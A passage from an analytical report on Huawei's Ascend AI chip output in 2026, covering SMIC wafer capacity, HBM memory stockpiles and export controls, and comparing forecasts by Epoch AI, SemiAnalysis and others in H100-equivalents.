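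Huawei gave up less logic than the drop in die size from 665 to 400 square millimetres suggests, partly because N+3 fits more circuits into the same area. Ahmad and Wagner found that one type of processor core with an almost unchanged design took up about 22% less area on N+3 than on N+2. If the Ascend's circuits shrank as much, a 400-square-millimetre die on N+3 would hold about as much as a 510-square-millimetre die on N+2. According to Epoch AI, a purported photograph of the 950PR also shows what seem to be separate input/output dies, so Huawei may have moved some functions off the compute dies.

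The yield calculation suggests that SMIC could have made the earlier dies, though McGuire concludes from the 950's lower processing power that it could not. With 14 to 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC could make the 910B only wastefully, and Huawei had little reason to pay for that while it still had millions of dies from TSMC, whose yields were better. Once that stockpile ran low, Huawei needed a design that suited SMIC, which could explain the 950's lower processing power. This explanation is still consistent with McGuire's view that few of the earlier dies came from SMIC.

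SMIC's existing capacity looks sufficient for the smaller die. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At two dies per chip and a 75% packaging yield, that takes 2 million good dies. With 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 40,000 wafers a year, or 17% of a capacity of 20,000 a month. If only 13% of the dies work, the share rises to about 44%, which is still feasible but would leave much less for SMIC's other customers.

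### Competition for SMIC's wafers

Within Huawei, Ascends compete for wafers mainly with phones. By the same approximation, about 460 Kirin 9020 dies fit on a wafer, and about 320 of them would work at a 70% yield. A wafer of Ascend dies would supply only seven or eight 910Cs, before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues think SMIC gave Ascends such a small share because phone processors "make better business sense" when yields on large dies are poor. The 950 improves the trade-off, but it still competes for wafers with Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9030, because both use N+3.

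Other designers want the same capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the wafer shortage as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices. That rate covers older processes too, but SMIC is unlikely to have many idle lines.

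Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei has more leverage over SMIC than any other customer and can restrict how much capacity goes to its rivals. Huawei's exact share of that capacity is unknown. TMTPost's July 2026 column *华为43%，寒武11%* gives Huawei 43% of the wafers on N+2, but it cites no source for this and its numbers conflict. It equates the 43% with 15,000 wafers out of a planned 70,000 a month, which is about 21%.

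Huawei's demand for wafers will probably keep growing. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's compute dies on N+3 as well.

Supply from Taiwan may have relieved some of this pressure. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei was still getting switches and server processors, including a 5nm processor, from TSMC through front companies, and they argue that this left SMIC with more wafers for Ascends. They also point out that the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi can order their processors from TSMC, so SMIC doesn't have to supply the whole Chinese phone market.

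TSMC denies supplying Huawei, and Patel and colleagues published no orders or shipping records to support their account. The Sophgo case is a reason to doubt the denial, but it doesn't show that such orders continued. If they did, the November 2026 rules could reduce Ascend production even without blocking any Ascend orders, because Huawei would have to move the switches and processors to SMIC, where they would use capacity that could otherwise make Ascend dies.

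## How memory supply limits output, and the revised forecasts for 2026

By 2026, Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory probably limited Ascend production more than its stock of TSMC dies did. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM by the time US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, supplied 11.4 million of them directly. At eight stacks per 910C, the 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if every stack ended up in a working chip.

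The Commerce Department announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. They also cover memory that foreign companies make with US technology, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), so they apply to Samsung and SK Hynix. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between the announcement and the deadline. Patel and colleagues say the controls cover anything more advanced than HBM2E. The controls probably covered HBM2E too, because most of the Samsung stockpile was HBM2E and buyers would have had no reason to rush to buy memory that stayed legal.

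### The argument that memory had become the limit

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Ascend dies and that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei's output instead. They expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of the year. They forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

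Even the low figure was slightly too high, because two million memory stacks are enough for 250,000 910Cs before packaging losses, or 200,000 if 80% of packages work.

CXMT had plenty of wafers and was already processing about 250,000 a month for DRAM, the ordinary memory used in computers and servers. But it had not yet installed the equipment to convert its lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues also point out that in trade talks China asked the US to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. This suggests that Chinese officials saw memory as the more urgent problem, though they may just have thought it the easier concession to win.

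### What was left of the stockpile

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still had about 2.8 million stacks of foreign memory at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory used for the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them at a packaging yield of 80%. The remaining stacks would be enough to assemble 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

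This result is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stacks because it is the difference between two large numbers. With a 70% share, the same calculation would leave enough stacks for 150,000 chips, and with 90%, enough for 410,000.

Which chips used the stockpile also matters. If all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 drew on the same 13 million stacks, Huawei would have used about 9.8 million of them. The rest of its 80% share would be enough for fewer than 60,000 more 910Cs. That would fit Patel and colleagues' expectation that the foreign memory would be nearly gone by the end of 2025.

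### Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, about five times what Patel and colleagues thought CXMT's memory could support. Epoch AI adds up four sources of memory, and the table converts each into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100, and its total implies about 0.79 of an H100 for a 910C.

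| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not standard HBM | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

Only 750,000 of these chips have standard HBM, slightly fewer than the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. All the growth therefore comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, so their forecast includes no chip comparable to the 950PR.

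The 750,000 figure is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, not a count of finished chips. Epoch AI notes that its own total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match only weakly confirms Epoch AI's total, because both figures are based partly on Huawei's own plans.

Epoch AI forecasts 28% to 40% less Chinese HBM, in gigabytes, than Patel and colleagues do. The forecasts for chips with Chinese HBM are closer, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000, because a 950DT uses less memory than a 910C. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will ship the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT in 2026, with four stacks of 24 gigabytes, rather than the 144-gigabyte version. The 240,000 chips would then contain about 23 million gigabytes, compared with 32 to 38 million in Patel and colleagues' 910Cs.

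Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so wafers started after July add nothing to 2026 output. These two timing assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, a smaller Chinese manufacturer.

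The smuggling estimate is the weakest part, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It is based on the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly helped smuggle HBM into China. Epoch AI assumes that their revenue above a normal level came from smuggling, converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% to Huawei. But revenue can rise for other reasons, and the method misses any other smugglers. Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this route had closed, because the companies' revenue was back to normal.

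Smuggling adds more to the forecast than the 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in some of its 2025 chips, which left enough memory in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Without smuggling in either year, the forecast total would be about 1.27 million.

### What the 950PR gives up

The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as a 910C, but its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second. The 910C has twice that bandwidth, and the 950DT, which has the same compute die as the 950PR, reaches 4 terabytes per second.

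Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. CXMT made enough LPDDR by early 2026 to supply hundreds of thousands of these chips. If CXMT did supply them, 990,000 of the Ascends in Epoch AI's forecast would have Chinese memory, but only 240,000 of those would have standard HBM.

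The effect of the lower bandwidth depends on the task. A language model first processes the user's request (prefill), then generates its answer one token, or word or part of a word, at a time (decoding). During prefill, the chip handles many tokens at once, so it does a lot of calculation each time it reads part of the model from memory. During decoding, it has to read the model again for every new token.

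Suppose a model takes up 80 gigabytes and the chip has to read all of it for each token. A 950PR needs at least 50 milliseconds for each read, so it can't generate more than 20 tokens a second for one user. A 950DT needs 20 milliseconds and could reach 50 tokens a second. Operators can serve many users with each read, which raises total output, but the 950PR is still at a disadvantage.

The 950PR therefore suits prefill and recommendation systems, and Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for decoding and training. But customers who want to generate a lot of text still need some chips with faster memory, so 750,000 950PRs cannot fully replace 750,000 910Cs.

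### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Prices suggest that memory is still scarce. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supply. A week earlier, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) put the increase at 20% to 50% over two months, depending on the contract, which brought the price to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The two reports may be comparing different contracts or dates.

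The price of the 950PR also rose, from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. That chip probably doesn't use standard HBM, so an HBM shortage can't fully explain the price rises. Demand is also very strong. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre, half the number in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026.

CXMT's progress is better evidence. The company began making small quantities of HBM3E, which is more advanced than Huawei's stockpiled memory, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. Its yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said that in tests the memory performed more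 like the previous generation, HBM3. That could be a problem for the 950DT, which needs about 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks. Standard HBM3 provides about 0.8.

No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs now looks too high for 2026, because that many chips would require nearly a million working HBM stacks, or 1.2 million with packaging losses.

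Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM, but does not name the source. Huawei's designs do not show where the memory dies come from, because another company could make them. In February 2027 Huawei will present a custom HBM with an interface twice as wide as the HBM4 standard, made by bonding five wafers together. 王 (2026) points out in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* that it is unclear whether this HBM is connected to the memory planned for the Ascend line.

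Some of the memory may still be foreign. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If that is a 24-gigabyte stack, the price is about $167 per gigabyte, eleven times the $15 in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Distributors may receive much less than the final price, but if they now charge more than $15 per gigabyte, the same revenue implies fewer smuggled chips. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules.

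There seems to be no public count of the Ascends Huawei has shipped in 2026. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out there by late August. That fits a dwindling stock of memory but could also just reflect demand. At the end of November, 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cited brokers' notes that the 950PR was in volume production, with a target still around 750,000 for the year. The notes also said the 950DT would be available at scale only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Brokers' notes are weak evidence, but the delay fits what Reuters reported about CXMT. If none of the 950DTs arrived before 2027, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.18 million chips, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

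The 950PR target may also be hard to reach. Epoch AI puts mass production of the chip in the first quarter, but Tom's Hardware reported that customers received samples in January and that full-scale shipments would come in the second half. To deliver 750,000 chips in six months, Huawei would have to ship 125,000 a month.

### The case that the shortage matters less

CXMT is expanding quickly, but too late to help Huawei in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production of HBM3E could start in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Even so, Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents with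 Chinese HBM in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips will get much more computing power from each gigabyte.

Huawei can also make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's current rack connects 72. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that such designs are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. They could well help with models that spread their work across many chips, but chips at opposite ends of a SuperPoD share slower connections, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this reduces performance. Larger systems also don't reduce the need for memory. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM is enough for only 29 full SuperPoDs.

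Huawei also looks stronger if output is measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more than computing power for decoding. On this measure, Epoch AI puts the Ascends with Chinese HBM at 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% by computing power. Applying the same method to all 1.5 million Ascends gives 5% to 6% of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2026. Epoch AI found that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar at $20,000, but at the price Reuters reports it would offer only about half as much.

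### How the forecasts for 2026 compare

Two other forecasts use B300-equivalents. Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, expected China to acquire about 320,000 in 2026, including about 80,000 from Ascends made in China. He thought most of the rest would come from legally imported H200s, but very few of those had arrived by July. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents.

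A B300 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100 in 8-bit calculations, the kind Epoch AI uses for most chips. The Institute for Progress's range is therefore roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents. The table converts the other forecasts the same way. The conversions are approximate, since a forecaster who used 4-bit calculations would get a higher ratio because the B300 is relatively faster at them.

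| Forecast | Date | Original figure | H100-equivalents | Assumed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | 200,000 to 240,000 | HBM from CXMT alone |
| Grunewald | Early 2026 | About 80,000 B300-equivalents | About 180,000 | HBM, with plenty of logic dies |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Mid-2026 | 240,000 950DTs | About 120,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
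| Epoch AI, all sources | Mid-2026 | 1.5 million Ascends | 880,000 | All memory, including foreign and non-HBM |

Epoch AI's total is much higher than the others but less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. More than 80% of Epoch AI's total comes from 950PRs and from 910Cs with foreign memory. Its figure for chips with Chinese HBM is the lowest in the table, and may still be too high given CXMT's slow start.
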